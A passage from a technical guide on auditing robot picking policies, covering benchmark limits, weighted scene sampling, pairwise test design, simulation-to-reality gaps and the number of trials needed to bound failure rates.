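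This preprint covers one task and a controller that had learned nothing, so it shows only that the test can be passed from memory. A version that used a trained model to locate its goals fell from 19 successes to 13, a drop that could be due to chance.

Evidence from other benchmarks suggests that trained policies do something similar. Fei and colleagues gave one of the strongest policies, OpenVLA-OFT, a blank instruction, and its success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed. When the instruction named another object in the scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot usually went for the original target. When Zhou and colleagues moved targets away from their usual places, OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some successes up to about 0.4.

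These policies do use their cameras, since success dropped to nearly zero when Fei and colleagues replaced all the images with black frames. The most likely explanation is that a policy recognises the scene from the image and then repeats the movement it learned for that scene, with some help from the wrist camera near the end.

That makes a good distractor score harder to interpret. Fei and colleagues take the small drop in performance from added objects as a sign that the policies had learned to attend to the target, although they also suspect that the policies memorised positions. A policy that moves to a memorised position will also ignore a dozen extra packets elsewhere on the table. It would look robust in the test but fail when a worker restocked the bin in a different order.

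An auditor can separate the two explanations by adding distractors and moving the target in the same scene. Swapping the target with a distractor is a stricter test, because a memorised movement then ends at the wrong object. LIBERO-X includes such swaps from Level 3. Average success across its five policies fell by 12.7 percentage points at that level, more than at any other.

New papers still report scores on the original LIBERO benchmark. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the policy ABot-M0 succeeded in all 500 of its LIBERO-Object trials and in 83% of the LIBERO-Plus variants of the same suite, and the LIBERO-Plus score is more informative for a buyer.

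### What an average over changes hides

LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 task variants, of which 1,525 test Layout. A policy could fail all 1,525 and still score almost 85% overall. ABot-M0 scored 80% overall, so a reader can't tell from that score alone whether it can cope with a changed layout.

The overall score can also rank two policies in the wrong order for a particular buyer. Fei and colleagues tested two versions of OpenVLA-OFT. One was trained on all four LIBERO suites together and used a wrist camera, while the other used only a fixed outside camera.

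| Version of OpenVLA-OFT | Overall | Layout | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| With wrist camera | 67.9% | 68.7% | 55.6% |
| Outside camera only | 55.8% | 69.9% | 10.4% |

The first looks much better overall, mainly because it copes with a moved camera. On Layout, the second is about a point ahead. The 12-point difference may matter very little in a warehouse cell where the camera is bolted to a frame and checked every morning. It could decide the purchase of a hospital robot that drives up to a shelf at a slightly different angle each time.

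The score also depends on which tasks go into the average. Fei and colleagues started with 14,000 variants, removed those that all or most of their models could do, and balanced the rest. This makes differences between policies easier to see, but it also means that 80% on LIBERO-Plus is not the share of ordinary disturbances a policy can handle. If ABot-M0 had succeeded in every variant they removed, its score on the original 14,000 would have been 86%. Its actual score would be below that, and would still come from simulated kitchens and tabletops.

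Averages over single changes overestimate success in scenes with several changes at once. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of unchanged scenes, in 72% when someone adds objects, and in 45% when the camera moves. Adding objects reduces its successes by a fifth. If the two changes did not affect each other, adding objects would also reduce the 45% by a fifth, to 36%. Fei and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT with 2,000 trials for each single change and each pair, and success under the pairs was consistently lower than this calculation predicts. A real bin can have new stock and evening light at the same time, so an auditor should ask for at least some combined tests, such as those in THE COLOSSEUM and LIBERO-X.

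Scores under the same benchmark name may also come from different tests. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) ran 1,506 of the LIBERO-Plus variants (15%) once each, whereas ABot-M0 ran all 10,030. LIBERO-PRO's developers used 50 trials per task, but *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes the official protocol as 20 trials per task on four of the five kinds of change. The published breakdown of LIBERO-Plus lists 2,293 variants in its Spatial suite, but ABot-M0's results list 2,402, with the same overall total. A vendor should give the version, the number of trials and the kinds of change along with its score.

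Time limits also affect the score. In LIBERO-X, raising the limit from the average human time to 1.1 times that noticeably increased success, while going beyond 1.3 times made little further difference. Slow picks may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a vendor could improve its score just by allowing more time.

### A ranking does not give a failure rate

SIMPLER, RoboLab-120 and RoboArena are mainly useful for comparing policies. Li and colleagues state that they did not design SIMPLER to reproduce a policy's real success rate. They evaluate the simulator with two measures. One is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates. The other, the mean maximum rank violation, is based on pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. It takes the largest gap in real success rate among each policy's misordered pairs, then averages these gaps over all policies.

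A simulator can have no rank violations and a perfect correlation with real results while its success rates are badly wrong. Both hold, for example, if three policies succeed in 30%, 20% and 10% of real trials and the simulator gives 90%, 80% and 70%. A buyer relying on the simulator would choose the best of the three policies, but that policy would still fail in 70% of real trials.

RoboLab-120 and RoboArena ranked the four policies tested on both in the same order. This is encouraging, but two unrelated rankings of four policies would match about one time in 24. Performance drops in simulation also correspond only loosely to drops on real robots. In THE COLOSSEUM, simulation results accounted for about 61% of the variation in results on a real arm. Collision rates were more than twice as high in SIMPLER as on a real table.

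RoboArena avoids the problem of simulation by testing policies on real robots, and Atreya and colleagues found that its rankings were more accurate than those of conventional single-site tests. But its scores are relative, like chess ratings, so the top-ranked policy may still fail often. Because evaluators choose their own scenes, the ranking also doesn't show how much clutter each policy faced.

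A buyer can use these three benchmarks to draw up a shortlist, but the figure in a contract has to come from trials in the buyer's own scenes.

### What the benchmarks rarely record

These scores give an auditor little evidence for judging the handling claim, that the robot's mistakes with objects will not injure anyone. RoboLab-120 comes closest, because its software logs wrong-object grasps, drops and gripper collisions as well as success. Yang and colleagues show why this is useful with a trial that counted as a success even though the robot grasped an orange nobody had requested and put it in the bin before completing the task. In a hospital, a robot that did the same could deliver a wrong medicine along with the right one.

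Several quantities that bear on injury are missing from the main scores of all seven benchmarks.

| Quantity | Closest thing in the benchmarks | What an auditor could request |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | RoboLab-120 logs gripper collisions; THE COLOSSEUM varies friction and mass | peak force in each contact, by object |
| Damage | RoboLab-120 logs drops | items broken, crushed or leaking per 1,000 picks |
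| People in the scene | no benchmark varies this | trials with a dummy hand or arm in the bin |
| Moving clutter | no benchmark varies this | trials in which objects roll, settle or arrive during the pick |
| Transparent or soft packaging | no benchmark varies this | separate results for clear bottles, film and bags |
| Refusal when the target is absent | examples in the LIBERO-PRO paper, without a score | share of such trials in which the robot stops |

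A count of collisions does not give the force of each contact, and simulators are also weak at estimating it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark underrepresents skills that need precise force control, and that results for such skills depend on how well the simulator reproduces contact. A force reading from a simulated glass jar would be of little use unless someone had compared it with a reading from a real jar. The auditor can get better evidence from a force sensor on the real arm during a few hundred ordinary picks.

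Tests of damage also need real goods. The objects in RoboLab-120 are rigid, so none of them can tear or spill. THE COLOSSEUM uses 78 computer models of household items as distractors and varies their selection and position, but it does not record what happens to them. Real trials like RoboArena's could show breakage, but only if the evaluators recorded it separately from their judgement of which policy did better. Datasets from working warehouses contain more realistic packaging, and the assessment of a warehouse arm will draw on them.

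The simulated benchmarks place distractors before the trial begins, and the distractors stay still unless the robot disturbs them. But in a warehouse bin, a worker may drop in another item while the arm is descending, or the pile may slide after the previous pick. Test sets for tracking include moving people, but most involve no grasping, so neither kind of benchmark covers a robot that reaches into a bin while a person does the same.

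A robot's ability to refuse a task matters most when stock runs out. The hospital robot may go to fetch saline and find its place on the shelf empty or filled with another fluid. Zhou and colleagues tested a policy in simulated versions of both situations. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the policy still closed its gripper where the bottle usually stood. When they put a tin of soup there instead, the policy picked up the soup. It also carried out the usual pick when the instruction was a string of random letters.

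They present these as examples, and their benchmark does not score them. An ordinary success rate would not help, because it counts stopping and taking the wrong bottle as equal failures.

A useful test would mix trials where the target is missing with ordinary ones, without telling the policy which is which. The tester would count how often the robot stops when the target is missing, how often it takes something else instead, and how often it stops even though the target is there. Without the third count, a robot that always stopped would get a perfect score.

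## Covering the scenes the robot will meet

Trials in the buyer's own scenes can give a misleading failure rate if the scenes are poorly chosen. A vendor's engineer who arranges a bin by hand may leave a little room around the target, and a sceptical auditor may bury it, so even honestly reported results from either may not match the robot's failure rate on site. To get closer to that rate, an assessor can write down the operating conditions, list the factors that vary within them, divide the scenes into classes, find out how often each class occurs, and draw test scenes at random from each.

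### From operating conditions to scene classes

The operating conditions should state which goods the robot will handle, how full the bins get, how the light changes during the day, where the camera sits and who can reach into the bin. They should also state what the approval excludes. If nobody has tested the robot with clear glass, the conditions can exclude it, and the operator then has to keep clear glass away from the robot.

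The assessor next lists the factors that may affect the robot. There must be a way to record each one on site, because otherwise nobody can find out how often it occurs.

| Factor | How to record it | Example levels |
|---|---|---|
| Number of distractors near the target | count objects within 1.5 target widths | up to 2, 3 to 5, 6 or more |
| Similarity to the target | compare the most similar neighbour | nothing alike, same shape, same brand |
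| Distance | gap to the nearest distractor | over 5 cm, 1 to 5 cm, touching |
| Occlusion | share of the target hidden from the camera | none, up to 20%, 20% to 50% |
| Lighting | light meter and time of day | day, evening, glare |
| Background | material of the bin or shelf | plain, patterned, shiny |
| Camera position | offset from the installed position | none, 1 cm, 3 cm |
| People's hands | position in the camera's view | none, at the edge, in the bin |

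The clutter score described earlier cannot replace the first four factors, because it measures only how busy an image looks. Similarity is the hardest factor to record because it has no agreed measure. Product families are a rough guide to similarity, but robots also confuse objects that people would not mix up, so the tester should choose some neighbouring objects at random.

Eight factors with three levels each give 6,561 combinations, far too many to test separately. An assessor can instead group scenes into *scene classes*, where the scenes in a class are alike in the two or three factors that seem to affect the robot most. For picking, good candidates are the number of objects close to the target and how much of the target is hidden. The other factors can vary within each class as they do on site. Scenes with a hand in the bin need their own classes and a separate result, because they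 concern the protection claim and would barely affect an average over all picks.

How often each class occurs has to be measured at the site. Guru and colleagues counted the objects near the target in DROID recordings, and an operator could adapt their method to random images from its own cameras, taken over several weeks so that they include restocking and sales. Five or more objects were nearby in 9.3% of the 396 DROID recordings, but even with that many recordings the 95% interval ran from 6.9% to 12.6%. If the operator also uses an AI model to count, a person should check a sample.

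If class k makes up a share wₖ of all picks, and the robot fails in a share pₖ of the trials in that class, the failure rate for the site is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

A hypothetical warehouse arm shows how much the weights matter.

| Close neighbours | Share of picks | Wrong-object picks in this class | Contribution to the site's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 60% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
| 3 to 5 | 30% | 1% | 0.30% |
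| 6 or more | 10% | 5% | 0.50% |
| **All picks** | **100%** | | **0.92%** |

The most crowded class accounts for a tenth of the picks but more than half of the errors. An unweighted average of the three rates would be 2.1%, more than double the true rate. If Christmas stock raises the most crowded class to 30% of picks and reduces the least crowded to 40%, the site's error rate rises to 1.9%, although the robot has not changed. A test report should therefore give the rate for each class as well as the overall rate, so that the buyer can recalculate it when the stock changes.

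Within a class, the tester should draw scenes at random, for example by rebuilding randomly chosen site photographs, rather than reuse one arrangement. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) describes tests of robot software over a space divided into 5,075 cells. One set of tests reached every cell but missed four of the study's failure patterns, because the software could behave differently on different inputs in the same cell. A class such as "3 to 5 neighbours, partly hidden" is much coarser than any of those cells.

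### Five factors in eleven scenes

Sampling scenes by how often they occur leaves some unusual combinations untested, such as glare after someone has knocked the camera. Testing every combination of just five factors from the first table (neighbours, similarity, occlusion, lighting and camera position), at three levels each, would take 3⁵ = 243 scenes, before any repeats.

*Pairwise testing*, a method from software engineering, reduces the number of scenes needed. The tester chooses scenes so that every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Five factors with three levels each form ten pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, so there are 90 to cover. Each scene covers ten of them, so a short list of scenes is enough.

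| Scene | Close neighbours | Most similar neighbour | Target hidden | Lighting | Camera offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 2 | nothing alike | none | day | none |
| 2 | up to 2 | same shape | up to 20% | evening | 3 cm |
| 3 | 6 or more | nothing alike | up to 20% | evening | 1 cm |
| 4 | 3 to 5 | same brand | none | evening | 1 cm |
| 5 | 3 to 5 | same shape | 20% to 50% | day | 1 cm |
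| 6 | 3 to 5 | same shape | up to 20% | glare | none |
| 7 | up to 2 | same brand | 20% to 50% | glare | 1 cm |
| 8 | 3 to 5 | nothing alike | 20% to 50% | glare | 3 cm |
| 9 | 6 or more | same shape | none | glare | 3 cm |
| 10 | 6 or more | same brand | up to 20% | day | 3 cm |
| 11 | 6 or more | same brand | 20% to 50% | evening | none |

These 11 scenes contain all 90 combinations. For instance, scenes 7 and 8 combine glare with a target that is 20% to 50% hidden. The tester has to watch for impossible combinations. If the target in scene 7 had no neighbours, nothing would hide it, so "up to 2" has to mean one or two there.

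*OGAM* (2026) applies the same method to the instructions given to a VLA. Combining every action with every object and destination in a scene gave 234 instructions, but pairwise coverage needed only 90. The method also labels each instruction by whether the robot should complete it, fail safely because it makes no sense in that scene, or treat it as hazardous. A scene list could use similar labels, so that it includes scenes where the target is missing.

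### What pairwise coverage misses

With five factors at three levels each, there are 270 ways to combine the levels of any three factors, and the 11 scenes cover 110 of them. No scene has glare and six or more neighbours, including one of the same brand. If the robot confuses shampoo with conditioner only when all three conditions occur together, these tests will not reveal it.

How much it matters to test conditions in combination depends on how many conditions a failure needs. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards agency NIST, reports that one or two factors cause most software failures, progressively fewer failures need three or more, and almost none need more than six. It warns that testing all pairs of factors is not enough. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe a medical-device fault that pairwise testing would probably have missed because it needed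 four conditions at once: a patient-requested dose just given, 31 days elapsed, an unchanged pump time and a charged battery.

*Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness* (2014) uses an illustrative mix in which 60% of faults need one condition to trigger them, 25% need two, 10% need three and 5% need four. The 11 scenes would trigger every fault that needs one or two conditions. They also contain 41% of the three-way combinations and 14% of the four-way ones. If each fault had a single triggering combination and all combinations were equally likely, the scenes would trigger about 90% of the faults in this mix. The figure could be much lower with a different mix, and nobody knows the mix for a new system in advance.

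Pairwise tests have a reasonable record in conventional software. In ten projects summarised by Kuhn and colleagues, testers using them found 2.4 times as many defects per hour as testers who chose cases by hand, and 13% more defects in total. *Can Pairwise Testing Perform Comparably to Manually Handcrafted Testing* (2017) reports a less favourable result for 45 industrial control programs. Pairwise tests were almost as good overall at finding faults as tests engineers wrote by hand, and equally good for 64% of the programs.

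The record may not carry over to a learned policy. A conventional software fault usually appears whenever its conditions occur, so one test of each combination is enough. A learned policy may fail in three of ten attempts at almost the same scene, so a single attempt would miss the weakness seven times in ten. The tester has to repeat each scene, or treat the list as a quick screening that can reveal problems but cannot rule them out. The share of the 11 scenes that the robot passes also does not estimate its success rate on site, because the list gives rare and common scenes the same weight.

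### Estimating a rate and searching for failures

When a tester samples scenes in proportion to how often they occur on site, the share of failed trials estimates the site's failure rate, but most trials go to easy scenes. If a dangerous arrangement makes up 1% of picks, 100 random trials have a 37% chance of missing it. A small sample can also contain mostly easy or mostly hard scenes by chance, which is one reason to fix the number of trials for each class of scene.

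A failure search uses earlier results to pick the next scene, so that it finds weak spots quickly. If a search produces 40 failures in 50 trials, the 80% rate measures how well the search found failures, and the robot might still fail only once in 1,000 ordinary picks. The tester learns what kinds of scenes cause failures.

*Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to predict a robot's score in untested scenes, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The robot then attempts the scene that should reduce the uncertainty most, and the result is used to update the model. The researchers ran 2,331 real trials over three tasks, varying the object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint. With a limit of 100 trials, the method typically saved 20 to 40 trials compared with random testing.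 An assessor could weight the predictions for a particular site, though the result would depend on the model's accuracy. The number of distractors was not one of the factors tested.

### Two-stage sampling in ROBOGATE

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) describes a much larger search in simulation. It varies eight factors, including friction, the object's mass and size, and the number of obstacles, from none to five. In the first stage, two simulated arms, one with a two-finger gripper and the other with suction, attempted 10,000 picks each. To spread the tests evenly, the method divides each continuous factor's range into as many slices as there are picks and uses every slice once.

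The second stage focused on the border between success and failure. The software divided the range of each continuous factor into ten parts and kept those where the arm succeeded in 30% to 70% of attempts. The two-finger arm then attempted another 10,000 picks within these ranges, always with at least one obstacle. Almost a third of these picks were of heavy, slippery objects, where the success rate fell most steeply.

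The two-finger arm succeeded in 33.3% of its picks in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. Neither figure predicts its success in a warehouse, because the first averages over evenly spread conditions, a mix no warehouse has, and the second averages over conditions chosen because they were borderline. The combined figure, 48.6%, depends on how many picks Kim ran in each stage.

The search is more useful for building a risk model, which estimates the chance of failure from the factors. Kim measures this model by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Random guessing would score 0.5. The second stage raised the AUC from 0.754 to 0.780, but part or all of this small gain may come from training on twice as many picks. Kim reports an AUC of 0.754 for a rival method with 20,000 evenly spread picks, identical to the figure for the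 first stage alone, so the comparison probably doesn't show what the extra picks would have achieved.

The paper turns its results into a formula for the friction μ* at which the arm succeeds half the time, given a mass of m kilograms:

μ*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

This gives 0.43 for a 0.1-kilogram object and 0.82 for a one-kilogram object. The text of the paper states 0.62 for the heavier object, and an engineer should not copy that number. Kim also suggests keeping friction above about 0.49 as an operating limit, but this is far too lenient because roughly half of the picks still fail at that point.

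The number of obstacles had no significant effect in this risk model, possibly because the arm followed a scripted controller, which does not have to pick out the target in a crowded image. ROBOGATE therefore gives a buyer a search method and a map of where gripping fails, but little evidence about distractors. Kim has not yet checked the map against a real robot.

A search is most useful alongside weighted sampling. If it finds that the robot drops clear bottles under glare, the assessor can look up how often clear bottles and glare occur together on site, make that combination a scene class, and run random trials in that class to estimate the drop rate.

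### Predicting failures from edited images

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboART, a method for finding weak spots without setting up new scenes. It starts with photographs taken by the robot's cameras at the beginning of ordinary picks. An image-editing model produces four versions of each photograph from an instruction, such as adding a person near the table. A vision-language model then chooses the version that best matches the instruction, or discards all four.

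The software feeds the edited image to the policy and measures how far the policy's internal representation of it is from those of familiar images. It flags the image as an anomaly if the distance exceeds a threshold. The researchers set the threshold so that the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's known failure rate. Their two policies each succeeded in about 65% of ordinary trials, so the software should flag about 35% of ordinary images. If it flags 80% of images edited to show blue light, RoboART predicts a 20% success rate under blue light.

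The researchers tested 12 changes: three colours of light, three colours of table, four added objects that partly covered others, a person nearby, and a different table height. They ran more than 500 real trials, at least 20 for each policy and change. Predicted and measured success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for the first policy and 19 for the second. The correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the 12 changes was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, where 1 is a perfect match. RoboART correctly predicted that the first policy would cope fairly well with added objects and people but badly with a new table height, which cut its success rate from about 65% to about 10%.

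With 20 real trials and 100 edited images for each change, random variation would produce an average difference of up to about 10 points between predicted and real results even if the method were perfect. The first policy's result is therefore about as good as the experiment could show. The researchers consider the other policy's 19-point difference roughly within the noise too, but it looks larger than chance alone would explain.

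RoboART has gaps that matter for clutter. Its edits leave shadows unchanged, and the overhead and wrist cameras may show the same added object with different shapes. It cannot detect changes that do not show in the image, such as a heavier bottle. It uses only the first image of each pick, so it misses anything that happens when the arm disturbs the pile. It may also miss look-alikes, because it flags images that are unfamiliar to the policy. A second bottle of a familiar brand might not look unfamiliar, but the robot could still take it. An auditor can use RoboART to decide which real scenes to set up first, but should not drop a scene because RoboART predicts the robot will do well in it.

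### What simulation can stand in for

Simulated picks take little effort to run, so they suit tests that need thousands of runs, such as finding out which of eight factors affect a policy. They can also show whether a new software version is worse than the last. Whether they can replace real trials depends on how closely simulated results match real ones.

For dense clutter, Guru and colleagues compared 295 real trials with 1,000 simulated scenes for each of five policies. They ran some of the real trials themselves, with one policy, and took the rest from RoboArena scenes with medium or high clutter. Simulated and real success rates correlated at r = 0.79, and the policies ranked in the same order in both.

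That correlation is computed from five points, one for each policy. The usual method for computing an interval for r converts it to z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3), and converts back. With r = 0.79 and n = 5, z is 1.07 and the margin is 1.39, so the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.99, which includes both no correlation and an almost perfect one. More real trials would make each point more precise but not add points. With 20 policies and the same r, the interval would run from about 0.53 to 0.91.

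The matching order is somewhat stronger evidence, because two unrelated rankings of five policies would agree completely only one time in 120. The simulator may therefore be useful for choosing between policies, but its success rates could still be wrong. Because the real scenes were not copies of the simulated ones, the comparison also cannot show whether a policy fails in the same scenes in simulation and in reality.

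Results can also differ between simulators. Kim trained a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a VLA, on one part of LIBERO, where it succeeded in 97.65% of tests. In 68 industrial scenes in another simulator, it failed every time, as did the six other VLAs Kim tested, even in scenes with ordinary light and well-placed objects. Kim attributes this to differences in rendering, physics and objects, and argues that the set-up was sound because a scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenes. But a scripted controller does not depend on the camera images or on the conversion of a VLA's output into arm movements, so a mistake in either could also explain the failures. The result is a good reason not to assume that a score from one simulator will hold in another, but it is weak evidence that these policies would fail on a real arm.

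Several effects of clutter are hard to simulate. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) list lighting, surface textures, contact physics and friction among the mismatches that can bias results based on simulation alone. They correct this bias by pairing some simulated trials with real ones, and report one case where the mismatch was too large for simulation to help.

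Simulating contact is a particular problem when many objects touch. Guru and colleagues could not rely on their simulator's contact records to tell whether an object lay in a box, partly because some records were wrong, so they added a geometric check. The same errors may affect counts of light touches on neighbouring objects, which is another reason not to rely on simulated collision rates.

Simulated suction can be unrealistically reliable. In Kim's simulator, the suction cup forms a fixed joint with whatever it touches, so the object cannot fall. Three suction arms attempted 30,000 picks in total, and none lost its grip. A real cup can leak on a crumpled bag or a porous carton, or peel away when a neighbouring packet catches the load. An assessor who needs a drop rate for these goods has to measure it with the real gripper and packaging.

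## How many trials are enough

Drawing test scenes at random gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, but a small sample leaves that estimate very uncertain. A robot that fails one pick in ten on average has a 12% chance of completing 20 picks without a failure. Before testing starts, the assessor therefore has to decide how many trials the claim requires.

### A run without failures

Suppose a robot fails in a share p of its picks, and one pick's outcome tells us nothing about the next. The chance of n picks without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that chance is 37% for 100 picks and just under 5% for 299. An assessor who sees 299 picks without a failure can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or worse at 95% confidence, because such a robot would do this well less than one time in 20. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for n gives

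n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

rounded up. For small p this is close to 3/p, which engineers call the rule of three.

If the robot fails once during the test, the assessor has to add the chance of exactly one failure, np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, to the chance of none, (1 − p)ⁿ, and find the n at which the sum drops to 5%. If it fails twice, the sum also includes the chance of exactly two failures.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
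|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 1 in 365 | 1,092 | 1,730 | 2,296 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 47,437 | 62,956 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

The second row is the limit on wrong items calculated earlier for the hospital robot. At 100 fetches a day, 1,092 fetches would take 11 days.

A robot must fail much less often than the limit allows to be likely to pass a test that permits no failures. One that fails once in 200 picks meets a limit of 1 in 100, but has a 22% chance of completing 299 picks without a failure. For a robot that fails once in 1,000 picks, the chance is 74%. Its vendor would be better off with the 628-trial test, which allows two failures, because the robot would pass it 97% of the time. Both tests protect the buyer equally, since a robot at the limit passes either one about 5% of the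 time.

That protection depends on choosing the test in advance. Suppose a tester plans 299 picks, continues to 473 if the robot fails once, and to 628 if it fails twice. A robot with a true failure rate of 1% then has a 9% chance of passing, because it gets three opportunities to pass.

### Twenty successes in twenty trials

Robot papers often report far fewer trials than needed, so an assessor has to work out which failure rates are consistent with the result. The usual method is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which gives the lowest success rate at which a result at least as good as the observed one would still have a stated chance of occurring.

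A robot with true success rate s succeeds in all 20 trials with probability s²⁰. Setting this to 0.05 gives a one-sided 95% lower bound of 86.1%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 13.9%. Gao and colleagues give 83.2% for the same result because their interval is two-sided. It puts 2.5% of the error probability at each end, so they solve s²⁰ = 0.025. A buyer who only wants to know how bad the robot might be can use the one-sided bound, but should check which kind a vendor has used before comparing bounds. With 18 successes in 20 trials, the two-sided lower bound would be 68%.

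Benchmarks have the same problem when they report results by task. RoboLab-120 runs ten trials per task, which Yang and colleagues estimate gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points for a single task if the robot succeeds half the time. They recommend at least 100 trials before drawing conclusions about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points. A vendor that cites its score on the task most like the buyer's may be relying on ten trials.

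*How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura et al., 2024) presents a bound that is tighter than Clopper-Pearson and holds at exactly the chosen confidence level. It adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the number of successes before calculating the bound. After 20 successes in 20 trials, a random number of 0 gives a lower bound of 86.1%, 0.5 gives 89.1%, and anything above 0.95 gives 100%. This randomness makes sense for researchers who calculate many bounds, but it is awkward in a contract, because two assessors with identical results would get different bounds and a vendor could redraw the number until the bound was high enough.

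### Telling 60% from 70%

Comparing two policies takes more trials than many buyers would expect. With n trials of each policy, the observed difference between success rates of 60% and 70% has a standard deviation of

√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / n)

Reliably detecting the true gap of 10 points requires it to be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the measured difference. Of that 2.8, 1.96 keeps the risk of declaring a difference between equal policies at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap. The standard deviation must therefore be about 3.6 points, which takes 356 trials per policy. Gao and colleagues give the same number and note that it does not account for related trials or for comparisons among several policies.

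Most published comparisons use far fewer trials than needed. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, discusses an example with 20 trials per policy, in which an 18-point gap still left more than a one-in-ten chance that the apparently worse policy was better. A buyer who chose between two arms on such a result would run that risk of picking the worse one.

Testing both policies in the same scenes can reduce the number of trials, because scenes that both pass or both fail give no information about which is better. According to the survey, 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point gap. The standard formula gives that number if the policies have different outcomes in about 30% of scenes. If their outcomes differ in half of the scenes, it gives 96 pairs, slightly more than the 93 trials per policy needed to tell a 50% success rate from a 70% one in separate scenes. An assessor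 can run a small pilot test to estimate how often the outcomes differ before fixing the number of trials.

### From picks to hours

Machine-safety standards express dangerous failures per hour, so the assessor has to convert the hourly limit to a limit per pick. If an arm attempts r picks an hour and may have at most λ dangerous failures an hour, the limit per pick is λ/r. The upper end of the band for performance level d is one dangerous failure in a million hours, which for an arm that makes 600 picks an hour is one in 600 million picks. By the rule of three, the assessor would need about 1.8 billion picks without a dangerous failure to show that the arm meets this limit.

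That many picks would take one arm 3 million hours, or about 340 years without a break. The required time is 3/λ hours at any arm speed, so a faster arm would have to make more picks. A hundred arms would still need more than three years, and the software would have to stay unchanged throughout.

Testing a hand detector can go faster than real use because testers can put a hand in the bin as often as they like. Confirming the limit worked out earlier, one missed hand in 4 million at four hands an hour, takes about 12 million test hands. Even at one every ten seconds, a test rig would need almost four years. If a guard reduced entries to one a month, each entry could carry a much larger risk, and about 4,100 tests would be enough for the same hourly limit. Keeping hands out of the bin can therefore strengthen the evidence more than additional testing.

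Engineers calculate this band from the hardware, as described earlier. The standards do not normally require them to prove it by running the machine for millions of hours. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one participant thought that longer testing earned a component a higher safety integrity level (SIL). Someone replied that the level comes from the architecture of the system and its analysis.

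Annex D of IEC 61508-7 covers statistical evidence for software. Ladkin's *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (2016) quotes its opening, which limits the guidance to pre-developed software with operational experience. The annex is informative, so it imposes no requirements. BSI's *BS IEC 61508-7* (2000) lists a table in the annex of the operating history needed for confidence in each SIL. By the arithmetic above, showing that a system meets the SIL 2 limit would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives an example of how a product might build up such a history, with 10,000 devices running for a year. Few robot makers have sold that many copies of one machine, and even fewer would leave its software unchanged for a year. exida's *Determining Software Safety* quotes the annex's warning that only people competent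 in statistical analysis should use its techniques.

The zero-failure formula requires each trial in the history to be an independent draw from the situations the software will meet, in the proportions in which it will meet them. It does not require every input to be equally likely, although exida's *Effects of Non‐Uniform Software Input Sampling on Confidence Levels* says that the annex's numbers come from a model that assumes this. *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) reports that some reliability engineers answered incorrectly when asked whether the annex's numbers hold for every distribution of inputs.

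A failure-free record in one warehouse therefore does not show that the arm will be as reliable in another with different stock. For an arm with a learned policy, trials can realistically support an upper limit on the failure rate down to about one in 1,000 or 10,000 picks. Safeguards have to provide any further reduction in risk, and the assessor needs separate evidence for them.

### Repeated trials in the same scene

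All these numbers apply only to independent trials. A tester who arranges ten bins and has the robot try each one 30 times gets 300 results, but they are much weaker evidence than single results from 300 different bins, because a robot that copes with a bin once will probably cope with it again.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of trials in each scene and ρ is the correlation between two trials in the same scene. A ρ of 0 means that the trials are independent, and a ρ of 1 means that they always have the same outcome. With 300 trials, 30 per scene and ρ = 0.2, the effective number is 300/6.8, or about 44. If none of the 300 failed, the assessor could rule out a failure rate of about 6.6%, not 1%. This is a rough figure because the formula was designed for averages, not for runs without failures, but it shows how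 much the repeats lose.

With ten scenes and ρ = 0.2, more repeats hardly help, because even an unlimited number of trials would be equivalent to only 50 independent ones. Spreading the same 300 trials over 100 scenes, with three in each, raises the effective number to 214. It is therefore usually more useful to spend time rearranging the bin than repeating a pick.

The correlation may be much higher than 0.2. Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, tested two policies that fold a shirt from five starting positions, five times from each. One policy succeeded in 72% of trials and the other in 80%, and all the failures came from the same two positions. For the 72% policy, these counts imply a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.75, depending on how its three successes from those positions were split between them. Its 25 trials therefore gave about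 as much information as six to eight independent ones. Five positions are too few for a precise estimate, but an assessor who has no figure for the robot in question should not assume a low correlation.

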